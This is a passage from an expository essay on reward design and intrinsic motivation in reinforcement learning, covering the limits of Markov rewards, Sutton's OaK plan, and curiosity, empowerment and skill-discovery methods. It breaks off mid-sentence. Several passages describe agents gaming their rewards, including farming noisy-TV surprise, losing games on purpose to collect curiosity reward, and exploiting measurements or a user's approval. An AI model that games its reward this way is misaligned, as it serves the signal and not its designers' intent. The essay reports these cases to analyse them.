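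In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found simple tasks that no *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the current step, can express. For example, a designer might want a robot on a grid to keep moving in the same direction, whichever it is. Always going left and always going up are both acceptable, so the reward must make both moves equally good in every square. But then a robot that zigzags left and up gets just as much reward. For the same reason, Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, no Markov reward makes choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy.

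A little memory solves the grid problem. If the robot's state includes the direction of its first move, the designer can reward it for continuing in that direction. The limit therefore comes from judging each step in isolation, not from using a single number.

Tasks with no matching reward are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated small random environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and picked random sets of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no matching reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who hopes to write one reward and use it everywhere may therefore need to know which environment the agent will live in.

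Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identified exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. Their theorem, which they also formalised in the proof-checking language Lean, concerns preferences between possible histories. A suitable reward exists if and only if these preferences meet five conditions. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

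- The designer can compare any two prospects, or is indifferent between them.
- The preferences never run in a circle.
- Mixing the same alternative into two prospects, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better.
- If one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

The fifth condition is about time. Adding the same step before two possible futures may shrink the difference between them, but can't reverse it. Together, the conditions allow the designer to write the value u of any history as

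u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where t is the next step, h is everything after it, r(t) is the reward for that step and γ(t) is a discount rate, which can vary from step to step. The grid task breaks the fifth condition. After a move to the left, the designer prefers another move left to a move up, but after a move up, the preference is the other way round.

Goals with limits can break the third condition. Suppose a family wants as many clean loads as possible, but no more than one broken plate a month on average. Working fast, the robot washes 100 loads a month and breaks two plates. Working carefully, it washes 60 and breaks one. The family prefers careful work, because fast work exceeds the limit. Now suppose the robot has a 50% chance of being switched off all month. Fast work then averages 50 loads and one broken plate, which is within the limit, while careful work averages only 30 loads,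 so the family prefers fast work. No fixed penalty per plate can reproduce this reversal, because the chance of being switched off halves the average total reward of both plans.

Whether this is a defect in the reward hypothesis or in the family's preferences depends partly on what should count as a rational goal. The five conditions also leave out goals that involve values that can't be compared at all, as some philosophers think is true of justice and mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this as a reason to doubt that rewards can capture every goal.

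Even when a suitable reward exists, an agent may be unable to learn from it, as happened to the birds rewarded only for eating. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that much of the history of rewards has had much less to do with what they can express than with how useful they are for computation.

### Rewards from measured outcomes

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue for *grounded* rewards, which come from consequences in the world, such as exam results, energy use or a person's heart rate. They object to training AI systems mainly on people's opinions of an answer before anyone has acted on it. For example, a person can rate a cake recipe by reading it, but has to bake and eat the cake to find out whether the recipe works.

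No single measurement suits every purpose, so one proposal is to have a neural network select and combine measurements to match what a user asks for. If the user wants to get fitter, the network might compute a reward from heart rate, sleep and step count. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would be used to adjust the network. Nobody would write a formula for fitness by hand, but designers would still decide what the agent can measure and how much the user's feedback counts.

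This reward can change, which partly addresses Vamplew and colleagues' concern about changing priorities. But the agent could exploit either the measurements or the user's approval, and critics have raised safety objections. Silver and Sutton only sketched the proposal and did not test it in an experiment.

### Sutton's OaK architecture

Sutton's own design, OaK (for "options and knowledge"), keeps the main reward fixed and has the agent invent smaller problems for itself. An *option* is a learned way of acting together with a rule for when to stop. The design builds on *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which has the agent learn only from ordinary experience, without special training sets or human assistance, on the grounds that such help doesn't scale with computing power.

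An abstract for Sutton's lecture at MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, lists five steps. For the household robot, they might go like this:

1. **Create a feature.** The robot constructs a new signal from its observations, for example one that is high whenever water is running from the tap.
2. **Pose a subproblem.** It sets itself the problem of making that signal high. The main reward still counts along the way, so flooding the kitchen would be a poor solution.
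3. **Learn an option.** It learns to reach for the tap, turn it, and stop once the water runs.
4. **Learn a model of the option.** It learns to predict what will follow, such as how long this takes and how much main reward it will gain or lose.
5. **Plan with the model.** It can now consider running the water, rinsing the plates and loading the dishwasher as three steps, without planning every movement of its arm.

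The steps run in parallel and never finish. Rinsing plates could lead to a feature for a stack of clean plates, which would create another subproblem. The robot ranks its features and works on the most promising ones. It also tracks how useful everything has been so that it can discard whatever is least useful. In Sutton's vision, only computing power limits how abstract these features can become.

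Every part of OaK has to learn continually, including the parts that create features and models. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* reports that Sutton considers this the main thing today's systems can't do, because new learning overwrites old and networks gradually lose the ability to learn. Part of his answer, according to the abstract in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, is to give each learned weight its own step size, which controls how fast the weight changes, and to tune that step size during learning. The loop also depends on inventing useful features, and there is no established general method for doing that. OaK is therefore a research plan, and nobody can yet build the whole agent.

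OaK would remove the need to write a reward for each skill, but somebody would still have to choose the main reward, the rule for ranking features and the form of the subproblems.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both men now have companies. Silver leads Ineffable Intelligence in London, which aims to build superintelligence with the methods that DeepMind used for its game-playing systems. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company is valued at $5 billion. In June 2026 it chose Google Cloud to supply computing power for "superlearners", the term Adshead (2026) uses in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*.

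Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen in 2026 and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes the lab's goal as an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, one of the lab's investors, the founders say they want agents to learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us".

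As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have published experimental results. Investors take the idea seriously enough to fund both companies, but their funding is not evidence that one fixed reward can sustain a lifetime of learning.

### How this differs from adding curiosity

A robot rewarded only for cleanliness opens an unfamiliar cupboard if it expects to find something useful, such as a sponge, and it learns to influence the family only if that leads to a cleaner kitchen. A curiosity bonus would make opening the cupboard rewarding in itself, and a social reward would do the same for influencing the family.

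OaK is somewhere in between. The robot practises turning on the tap because it has set itself that problem, which looks a lot like intrinsic motivation. But solving the subproblem doesn't add to the main reward, so once the robot has learned to turn on the tap, it uses the skill only when it predicts a benefit while planning. A pointless subproblem can waste the robot's effort, but it won't leave the robot wanting to turn on the tap for its own sake.

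Silver and colleagues also allow for intrinsic rewards. They note that the reward an agent learns from can differ from the designer's goal, as long as it serves that goal, and cite Singh's evolutionary work as an example. The practical disagreement is over whether designers should build in curiosity or let the agent discover that curiosity is useful.

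## Can curiosity serve as a reward?

To make an agent curious, a designer needs a rule that expresses curiosity as a numerical reward. The oldest rule rewards the agent for prediction errors. It draws a household robot to unfamiliar cupboards, but also to television static, which the robot can never learn to predict. Much of the research since 1991 has tried to keep agents interested in unfamiliar things they can learn about without also drawing them to unpredictable noise.

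### Error and progress

In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving a reinforcement learner a *world model*, which learns to predict what will follow from the agent's actions, and rewarding the agent when the model is wrong:

r = ‖ŝ − s‖²

Here ŝ is the observation the model predicted, s is what the agent then observed, and the double bars denote the distance between them. A reward of this kind is called *prediction-error curiosity*. The model trains on each new observation, so familiar things soon give little reward and the agent moves on.

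The rule fails when something is random. Suppose the robot can press an unfamiliar switch or toss a fair coin. Its squared error in predicting the switch starts at 1 and halves with each press. For the coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the squared error stays at 0.25.

| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
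| Switch: error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Coin: error | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Switch: fall in error since the last visit | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Coin: fall in error since the last visit | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From the fourth visit on, the agent always gets more reward from the coin than from the switch. Schmidhuber's own example was an agent in front of a television showing white noise, and researchers now call this the *noisy-TV problem*.

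His solution, also from 1991, was to reward *learning progress*, which is the fall in error, instead of the error itself. The agent then earns 0.5, 0.25 and so on from the switch, for a total that never exceeds 1, and nothing from the coin. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that the reward can also be negative, because an update sometimes makes predictions worse.

In 2010, Schmidhuber restated the idea in terms of compression. According to *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), the reward in this version is proportional to how fast the agent's record of its history shrinks as its model improves. For example, a record of 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten takes 1,000 bits if the agent treats the coin as fair, but about 470 bits once it has learned the bias. The agent is rewarded for that reduction, but it gets no reward from a fair coin, because that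 record stays at 1,000 bits whatever the agent learns.

In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner developed a version for robots called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. It measures how fast prediction error is falling in each region of the space of sensations and movements (*Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, 2026). Such systems mostly choose the actions with the highest estimated progress, but *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) explains that they choose some at random to discover new ones. Such a robot would ignore the coin, master the switch, and then practise something like stacking cups until it stopped improving. Later researchers used the same signal to choose goals.

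### The cost of measuring what an agent has learned

The table assumes that the robot knows its average error on the coin. In practice, it has to estimate progress from individual tosses. Suppose its model predicts 0.5, the coin lands heads, which counts as 1, and the robot moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards 1, to 0.6. The error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which looks like progress of 0.09. The next toss moves the prediction again, so the robot keeps receiving a reward of at least 0.09 per toss on average, although it learns nothing. It could detect the mistake by testing the old and new predictions on fresh tosses, but it would need many of them.

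*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports this problem in a simulated world where some cells showed random patterns. After 35,000 steps, the world model of an agent rewarded for progress on single observations had an average error of 2.94. The error was 2.35 for an agent that moved at random, although both figures varied by about 0.4. An agent rewarded for raw error did worse than either.

Measuring progress also requires the agent to score the same observation twice, before and after learning from it. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) shows that this requirement generally rules out using prediction errors from models that learn by reading their recent history instead of changing their weights. One alternative is to train a second model to predict how the error will change. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, which describes learning progress as "an abstract target rather than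 a defined quantity", instead infers progress from changes in the model's parameters.

*Information gain* has a more exact definition. It is the change in the agent's beliefs caused by a new observation o:

r = KL( p(θ | h, o) ‖ p(θ | h) )

where θ stands for the unknown facts about how the world works and h for the agent's history so far. If the robot thinks it equally likely that a switch operates the lamp or the fan, the first press earns 1 bit and later presses earn nothing. Tossing a coin that it knows to be fair also earns nothing.

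The designer must still decide what the information should be about. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an agent rewarded for information about the current state of the world can keep collecting reward from a fair die. Each throw gives it about 2.6 bits by revealing how the die landed. Information about lasting facts, such as whether the die is fair, eventually runs out. In practice, agents also have to approximate information gain, because a neural network can have millions of parameters and no agent can track a probability for every possible combination of their values.

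### Predicting only what the agent can affect

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. They kept prediction error as the reward and changed what the agent had to predict. An agent that predicts every pixel of a tree in a breeze will always be wrong about the leaves, even though the leaves don't matter to it. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) works in four steps:

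1. An encoder network turns the images before and after an action, s and s′, into two lists of features, φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. An *inverse model* uses both lists to guess which action the agent took. Training it also trains the encoder.
3. A *forward model* uses φ(s) and the action to predict φ(s′).
4. The agent receives r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η sets the size of the reward.

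The motion of leaves doesn't help identify which action the agent took, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent it, and it can't cause errors in step 4. The designers chose the networks and the weights in the training objective, but they did not list which objects mattered.

One test of ICM used a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, where the only extrinsic reward was 1 for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps away, it never found the vest without curiosity and always found it with ICM. From 350 steps away, each method had only three runs. ICM succeeded in two of them, and a version that predicted pixels succeeded in none. When white noise covered 40% of the image in the 270-step task, ICM still scored perfectly, while the pixel version did poorly.

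In Super Mario Bros., an agent with no reward except curiosity crossed more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying sent it back to scenery it could already predict. It did not get past a pit that required a sequence of 15 to 20 exact key presses.

A curious agent can also lose skills when it runs out of new things to see. After training on the first level, the Mario agent covered an average distance of 319 on the third level. More training there, still with only curiosity as its reward, reduced this to 97. The agent couldn't get past a difficult point and had already learned to predict most of what came before it. With almost no reward left, its policy deteriorated. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom, although boredom doesn't usually make people lose skills.

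### Playing games without seeing the score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., virtual mazes and simulated robots. They also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal too much about the task. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every moment alive is enough to produce a high score.

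The study compared several ways of turning images into features. Curious agents that used features learned by an inverse model, as in ICM, earned more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Those that used features from a network with random, untrained weights did so in 70%. Agents that predicted pixels did poorly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated their prediction errors.

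In Breakout, the ball removes bricks one at a time and leaves increasingly complicated patterns, so an agent looking for surprises also collects points. Losing the last life restores the original wall of bricks, which the agent can already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at arranging challenges to guide a player through a game. If so, the points came partly from human design of the environment. A kitchen doesn't become more interesting as a robot gets better at cleaning it. Beating an agent that acts at random is also a weak test, and curious agents failed it in some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

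The study also gave an agent in a maze control of a television. ICM's features can ignore noise unrelated to the agent, but here the agent changes the channel itself. The picture therefore helps the inverse model work out which action the agent took, while the forward model can't predict what will come up next. As a result, the agent can earn reward by changing channels without making any progress.

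### Random network distillation

Later that year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, separated four causes of prediction error. The agent may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack necessary information or be too simple, or training may fail to find a good model. Only the shortage of examples indicates something new. Their method, *random network distillation* (RND), avoids randomness and unsuitable models by giving the agent a prediction problem with a fixed answer:

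1. The designer creates a *target* network f with random weights, which never change.
2. The agent trains a *predictor* network f̂ to produce the same output as f for each observation it encounters.
3. The agent receives r = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖² for reaching the observation s′.

Although the target's output is meaningless, the predictor's error is usually lower on familiar observations than on new ones because it has trained on the familiar ones. In principle, the predictor could copy the target perfectly, even on new observations. In a test with handwritten digits, though, its error on a rare digit fell only as it trained on more examples of that digit.

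RND solves the coin problem because a coin shows only two faces, and the predictor soon learns the target's output for both. Static is harder for RND because nearly every frame is new. In *Curiosity-Critic*'s simulated world, RND kept rewarding the agent for visiting the random cells, just as raw prediction error did.

Burda and colleagues also have the agent count curiosity rewards from later games when it estimates future reward. A player who attempts a risky jump to reach a secret room may lose the game, but can still enjoy finding the room in the next one. If the agent counted points the same way, it could collect an easy reward near the start, lose deliberately, and repeat. It therefore estimates its future points and future curiosity reward separately, then adds them.

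### Montezuma's Revenge and the rest of Atari

Montezuma's Revenge had long been a standard test of exploration because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. An RND agent that received no points found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. When the agent also received points, one run visited all 24 rooms and completed the level. RND averaged 8,152 points, more than three times the score of the same learning algorithm without a bonus. Burda and colleagues believed RND was the first method to beat the average human on the game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

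The experiments used six games that are hard to explore. In this table, "prediction error" refers to an agent that predicted random features of the next observation.

| Game | RND | No bonus | Prediction error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
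| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

The prediction-error agent's low score in Montezuma's Revenge came from a real noisy-TV problem. The experimenters had made the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action. At the boundary between two rooms, the agent could never predict which room it would be in after its next step, so it kept going back and forth.

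Even in Montezuma's Revenge, RND had limits. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and the last two doors are locked. The agent has to save keys for them by leaving easier doors closed, which it rarely did. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles the consequences of short-term decisions, but not long-term plans. Once the agent had collected all the points it had learned to get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because dangerous situations were rare in its experience. An agent in a kitchen might be drawn to near-accidents for the same reason.

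The table shows that success in Montezuma's Revenge doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues, 2020) tested several bonuses on a wider range of games, using the same underlying learning algorithm for each. The bonuses raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge, but on the other games that are difficult to explore, they brought no meaningful improvement over occasionally acting at random. On easier games, the methods that did best in Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than this simple rule. The paper suggests that changes in network architecture may explain much of the earlier progress on Montezuma's Revenge. Those changes can't explain all of RND's advantage, since Burda and colleagues compared it with the same learner without a bonus. But the results do undermine the use of one game as evidence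 for a general reward.

*Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) addressed another weakness of RND, which is that the bonus disappears as the world becomes familiar. Its reward multiplies novelty within an episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime:

r = r_episode × min(max(α, 1), 5)

1. The agent stores features of each observation in a memory that it empties at the end of the episode. As in ICM, it learns the features by guessing its own actions.
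2. It compares each new observation with the most similar ones in memory. The episodic reward r_episode falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of similar observations.
3. It computes α from the RND error. Observations with an average error have an α of 1, and more surprising ones have a higher α.
4. It multiplies the episodic reward by α, which the formula keeps between 1 and 5.

Suppose a cupboard is unusual enough for an α of 3. The first look in an episode earns a reward of about 3, and the fourth about 1.5. Years later, the cupboard is familiar and α has fallen to 1. The first look in each episode still earns about 1, so the agent keeps exploring, but the method depends on having episodes. If a robot worked for years without a reset, somebody would need to decide when to empty its memory, perhaps every morning.

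Agent57, which DeepMind built on Never Give Up in 2020, is the closest thing to a reply to Taïga and colleagues. It beat a standard human score in all 57 games of the usual Atari set. A separate controller learned how much weight to give curiosity in each game, which fits the finding that a bonus can help in one game and hurt in another. Agent57 also combined several other improvements, so its scores don't show what the bonus contributed. Never Give Up has held up well in newer tests, including a comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026).

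### Rewarding disagreement

An agent can also estimate how much it has left to learn by training several models and checking whether they agree. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five, in these steps:

1. Each model starts with different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience.
2. All five predict the features of the next observation from the current observation x and a possible action a.
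3. The agent receives the variance of their predictions,

r = (1/5) Σₖ ‖fₖ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²,

where fₖ is the prediction of model k and f̄ is the average of all five.

Suppose the models have seen only a few coin tosses and predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The variance of these predictions is 0.04. After many tosses, all five models predict about 0.5 and the variance is near 0, although each prediction is still off by about 0.5 on every toss. On the unfamiliar switch, the models disagree until they have enough examples. Disagreement is therefore a practical substitute for information gain, but it requires training five models instead of one, and it gives no reward when all the models make the same wrong prediction.

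The formula doesn't contain the next observation, so an agent can calculate the reward before it acts. Pathak and colleagues used this to adjust the policy directly by following the gradient of the reward, without reinforcement learning. With this method, a real robot arm learned to interact with objects from scratch. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) extended this idea with Plan2Explore, which computes disagreement inside a world model. Plan2Explore trains its exploration policy on imagined sequences of steps, so the agent can seek out places it predicts will be informative instead of finding out only after it reaches them.

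Plan2Explore scores each imagined step separately, which can count the same discovery several times. If the robot is unsure what is behind one door, a plan that opens the door five times gets credit five times. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, instead estimate the information gained over a whole plan, with a reward that has the form

r_t = log(D_t + N − O_t).

D_t is the models' disagreement at step t, N is an estimate of noise, and O_t is the part of the disagreement that overlaps with earlier steps in the plan. With a disagreement of 1 and noise of 0.1, opening the door for the first time earns log 1.1, or about 0.10. Opening it again earns about −1.66 because the overlap is about 0.91. Opening another door also earns about 0.10 if the models' disagreement about it is unrelated to their disagreement about the first.

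Joseph and colleagues compared CIG with six other methods on twelve tasks, five of which included a television whose noise depended on the agent's actions. In the three noisy grid-world tasks, RND, ICM and three others almost never succeeded. Only CIG and Plan2Explore, which both judge novelty over a lifetime by disagreement alone, kept succeeding. In one task without noise, CIG succeeded about ten times as often as Plan2Explore.

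CIG had the highest overall score, but other methods did better in some tasks. In a maze without noise, a method that seeks varied observations succeeded about twice as often as CIG. A combined method also did better in a noisy button puzzle, for reasons Joseph and colleagues can't fully explain. They planned only about 15 steps ahead, and the computation needed to calculate the reward grows with the cube of the plan's length, so a robot planning a whole afternoon would need an approximation.

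### Seeking places with many possible futures

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, reward the agent for reaching situations from which it is hard to tell where it will end up. Their method, C-TeC, works as follows:

1. The agent picks a past state s and action a, and a state s_f that it reached some random number of steps later in the same run.
2. It trains one network, φ, to represent the state and action, and another, ψ, to represent the later state. Training moves matching pairs closer together and mismatched pairs further apart.
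3. The agent receives r = ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(s_f)‖, the distance between the two representations.

With perfect representations, this reward is higher when the agent's possible futures are more varied and when they consist of states it has often visited. C-TeC therefore favours places that are distant in time but not completely unknown. Each new place the agent reaches becomes part of its experience, which moves the frontier of its exploration outwards.

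In simulated mazes, agents trained only with C-TeC covered more ground than agents trained with ICM, RND or a method that seeks varied observations. A simulated humanoid trained with C-TeC learned to escape a U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall, which no agent trained with the other methods did. In Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, C-TeC agents unlocked more achievements than agents trained with ICM or RND. C-TeC did better than ETD, a similar method that keeps a memory of each episode, in the humanoid maze and a version of Craftax, but worse at moving a cube with a robot arm. The designers chose a different distance measure for Craftax than for the robots. In some tests they also specified which part of the state to explore, such as the position of the cube.

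Adding random noise to the observations didn't affect C-TeC, because noise that changes at every step doesn't help to match a state with its future. But C-TeC's formula would still reward randomness that decides where the agent goes. A robot in a lift that took it to random floors, for example, would keep earning reward because its futures would stay varied even after the floors became familiar. Mohamed and colleagues consider it an advantage that C-TeC's reward, unlike those of ICM and RND, doesn't fall to zero as the agent covers its world. This prevents the kind of collapse seen in the Mario agent, but it also means that a long-lived agent can keep earning reward after there is nothing left to learn.

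### When the best policy misses the best evidence

All these experiments measure what agents learned in a limited time. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, ask what an agent would do if it maximised its intrinsic reward perfectly. They imagine a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off a display. Play mode keeps the display on, showing a random colour and a digit that the agent controls. The agent would hear the alarm in either mode and already knows the rule that governs the display.

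Inspection is more informative than play. An agent that inspects can work out everything the display might have shown, but an agent that plays can never be sure that a silent alarm won't ring later. Yet each random colour adds 1 bit of surprise, so an agent rewarded for surprise skips inspection, however much weight it gives to the future. An agent given a bonus for rarely seen observations also skips inspection if it plans at least 64 steps ahead.

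Some rewards for changes in belief can favour less informative choices, because the total reward can depend on whether the agent learns something at once or in stages. Viteri and colleagues prove that the total undiscounted information gain is always higher for a more informative policy if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability. Their measure of exploration gives credit for learning any fact about the world, so a robot could score well by spending years recording where crumbs fall without learning to pick them up.

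## Can agents invent their own skills and goals?

Some intrinsic rewards are based on what the agent can make happen rather than on what it learns about the world. The simplest measures how much control the agent has over what happens next. Later methods reward the agent for learning distinct skills, or let it set its own goals and practise reaching them.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment* is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about its future states. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. For an agent in state s,

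E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), over all ways of choosing A,

where A is the next action, or the next K actions, S′ is the state that follows them, and I is mutual information.

Suppose a robot can move up, down, left or right on a grid. From a cell in the middle, the four moves lead to four different cells, so where the robot ends up shows which move it made, and its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit walls and leave the robot where it is, so there are only three outcomes and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A cell beside a single wall still has 2 bits, because staying put counts as a fourth outcome. If the floor is so slippery that the robot slides in a random direction whatever it does, its empowerment is 0.

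The slippery floor shows why noise doesn't attract an empowered agent. Mutual information equals the variety of possible outcomes minus the randomness that remains once the action is known:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s),

where H is entropy. Television static that the agent can't affect adds the same amount to both terms and cancels out.

With two moves, the robot can reach nine cells from the middle of a large grid (3.17 bits) but only six from a corner (2.58 bits). *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that in any world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in K steps.

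### Estimating empowerment with a neural network

The standard way to calculate empowerment goes through every sequence of actions and every state. Five actions and a horizon of five steps give only 3,125 sequences, but a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions. Mohamed and Rezende replaced the exact calculation with a lower bound that a neural network can learn from experience:

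1. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(A; S′ | s) also equals H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s). This is the uncertainty about the action beforehand, minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing the result.
2. The agent chooses its own actions, so it can calculate H(A | s). To calculate H(A | S′, s), it would need p(a | s′, s), the true probability of each action given the result, which it doesn't know.
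3. The agent trains a network q(a | s′, s) to guess the action from the states before and after it. The network's average error, −E[log q(a | s′, s)], exceeds H(A | S′, s) by the KL divergence between p and q, which is never negative.
4. Replacing the unknown term with this error gives

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log q(a | s′, s)],

and the two sides are equal when q matches p.

The right-hand side requires only examples of actions and their results, which the agent can collect. The agent trains q on these examples, adjusts its choice of actions to raise the bound further, and repeats.

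In the corner, a robot that tries all four moves equally often starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about its action. An untrained network gives each move a probability of 1/4, so the bound is 0. The robot hits a wall half the time, and even a perfectly trained network can't distinguish which wall it hit. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty in those cases, or 0.5 bits on average, so training raises the bound to 1.5 bits. If the robot then tries each wall half as often as each open direction, the bound reaches 1.58 bits, the corner's true empowerment.

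Curious agents with ICM also train a model to guess their actions, but they use it only to decide which features to predict. In the empowerment method, the accuracy of the guesses is part of the reward. The agent acts by estimating the empowerment of the states it could move to and taking the action with the highest expected empowerment, not by following the choices it uses to measure empowerment.

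### What empowered agents do

Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates of empowerment with exact values in small grid worlds and found that both peaked in the same places. Empowerment was highest in the centre of a single room and, in a pair of rooms, near both doors. An immovable box lowered the empowerment of the cells around it, while a box the agent could push raised it.

Some of the resulting behaviour looks purposeful. In a maze filling with lava, the agent built a wall across a corridor to keep the lava out. In another world, the agent was most empowered next to a key until it picked the key up, and then next to the door the key opened. An agent in a physics simulation learned to run away from a predator that sent it to a random location whenever it was caught. The designers wrote no reward for safety, keys or doors, but they did give the agent bricks to lay. They also set the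 horizon to five steps in all of these experiments, so the agent ignored anything further away.

A short horizon can also hide the agent's control. Suppose a lamp lights only if the robot presses two different buttons in a row. If the robot chooses both presses at random and doesn't remember them, neither press alone gives any information about the lamp, so the one-step scores add up to 0. The pair of presses gives 1 bit. Belikov uses a similar example to argue for measuring several steps together.

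But even with a longer horizon, an empowered agent could play indefinitely with a toy such as a switch with a hundred settings, which offers more than 6 bits of control. Belikov suspects that no change to the agent can solve this problem and proposes a future experiment that changes the environment instead. Each action would use energy, and low energy would make actions unreliable, so the agent would lose control unless it left the switch to recharge.

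### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

An agent can also measure its control in whole behaviours instead of single movements. *Skill discovery* means learning a set of distinguishable behaviours without a task reward. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a widely used method, DIAYN, that works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the agent picks a skill number z at random, for example from 1 to 8, and keeps it until the end.
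2. The policy chooses actions based on the state and the skill number.
3. A classifier q(z | s) guesses the skill number from each state the agent visits.
4. The agent receives r = log q(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of picking that skill, here 1/8.

If the classifier gives every skill the same probability, the reward is 0. If it gives the correct skill a probability of 1/2, the reward is 2 bits, and if it gives a probability of 1, the reward is 3 bits. On average, this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states, for the same reason as in Mohamed and Rezende's method. The policy and the classifier both do better when skills are easy to identify, so training is more stable than it would be if they competed.

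An earlier method also learned how often to pick each skill. It soon picked only a handful, because the most distinctive skills got more practice and became even more distinctive. DIAYN avoids this by picking every skill equally often.

With no task reward, a simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips. A one-legged robot learned to hop and dive, and a four-legged "ant" learned to walk along many curved paths, though never in a straight line. In Mountain Car, where a car must climb out of a valley, some of the learned skills got the car to the goal.

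The weakness is that skills can be easy to identify without being usefully different. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference in states is enough to tell skills apart. A household robot could learn to hold its arm at eight heights a few centimetres apart and earn the full 3 bits at every step, and it would earn no more for crossing the kitchen. In Belikov's example, an agent in the middle of a circular room divides the room like a pie, with one slice per skill, and never goes far from the centre.

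DIAYN partly counters this with a bonus for acting randomly. A robot whose arm wobbles has to keep its eight positions far enough apart for the classifier to distinguish them, but gains nothing by moving them further apart. Designers can also limit what the classifier sees. In one experiment where the ant had to visit a series of points, Eysenbach and colleagues showed the classifier only the ant's centre of mass. This produced skills for moving around and improved the result, but it relied on a person knowing that location mattered.

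### Rewarding distance

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, trace the problem to mutual information itself, which depends on whether skills lead to different states but not on how far apart those states are. They measure how far apart two states are by the smallest number of steps it takes to get from one to the other. Their method, METRA, has four parts:

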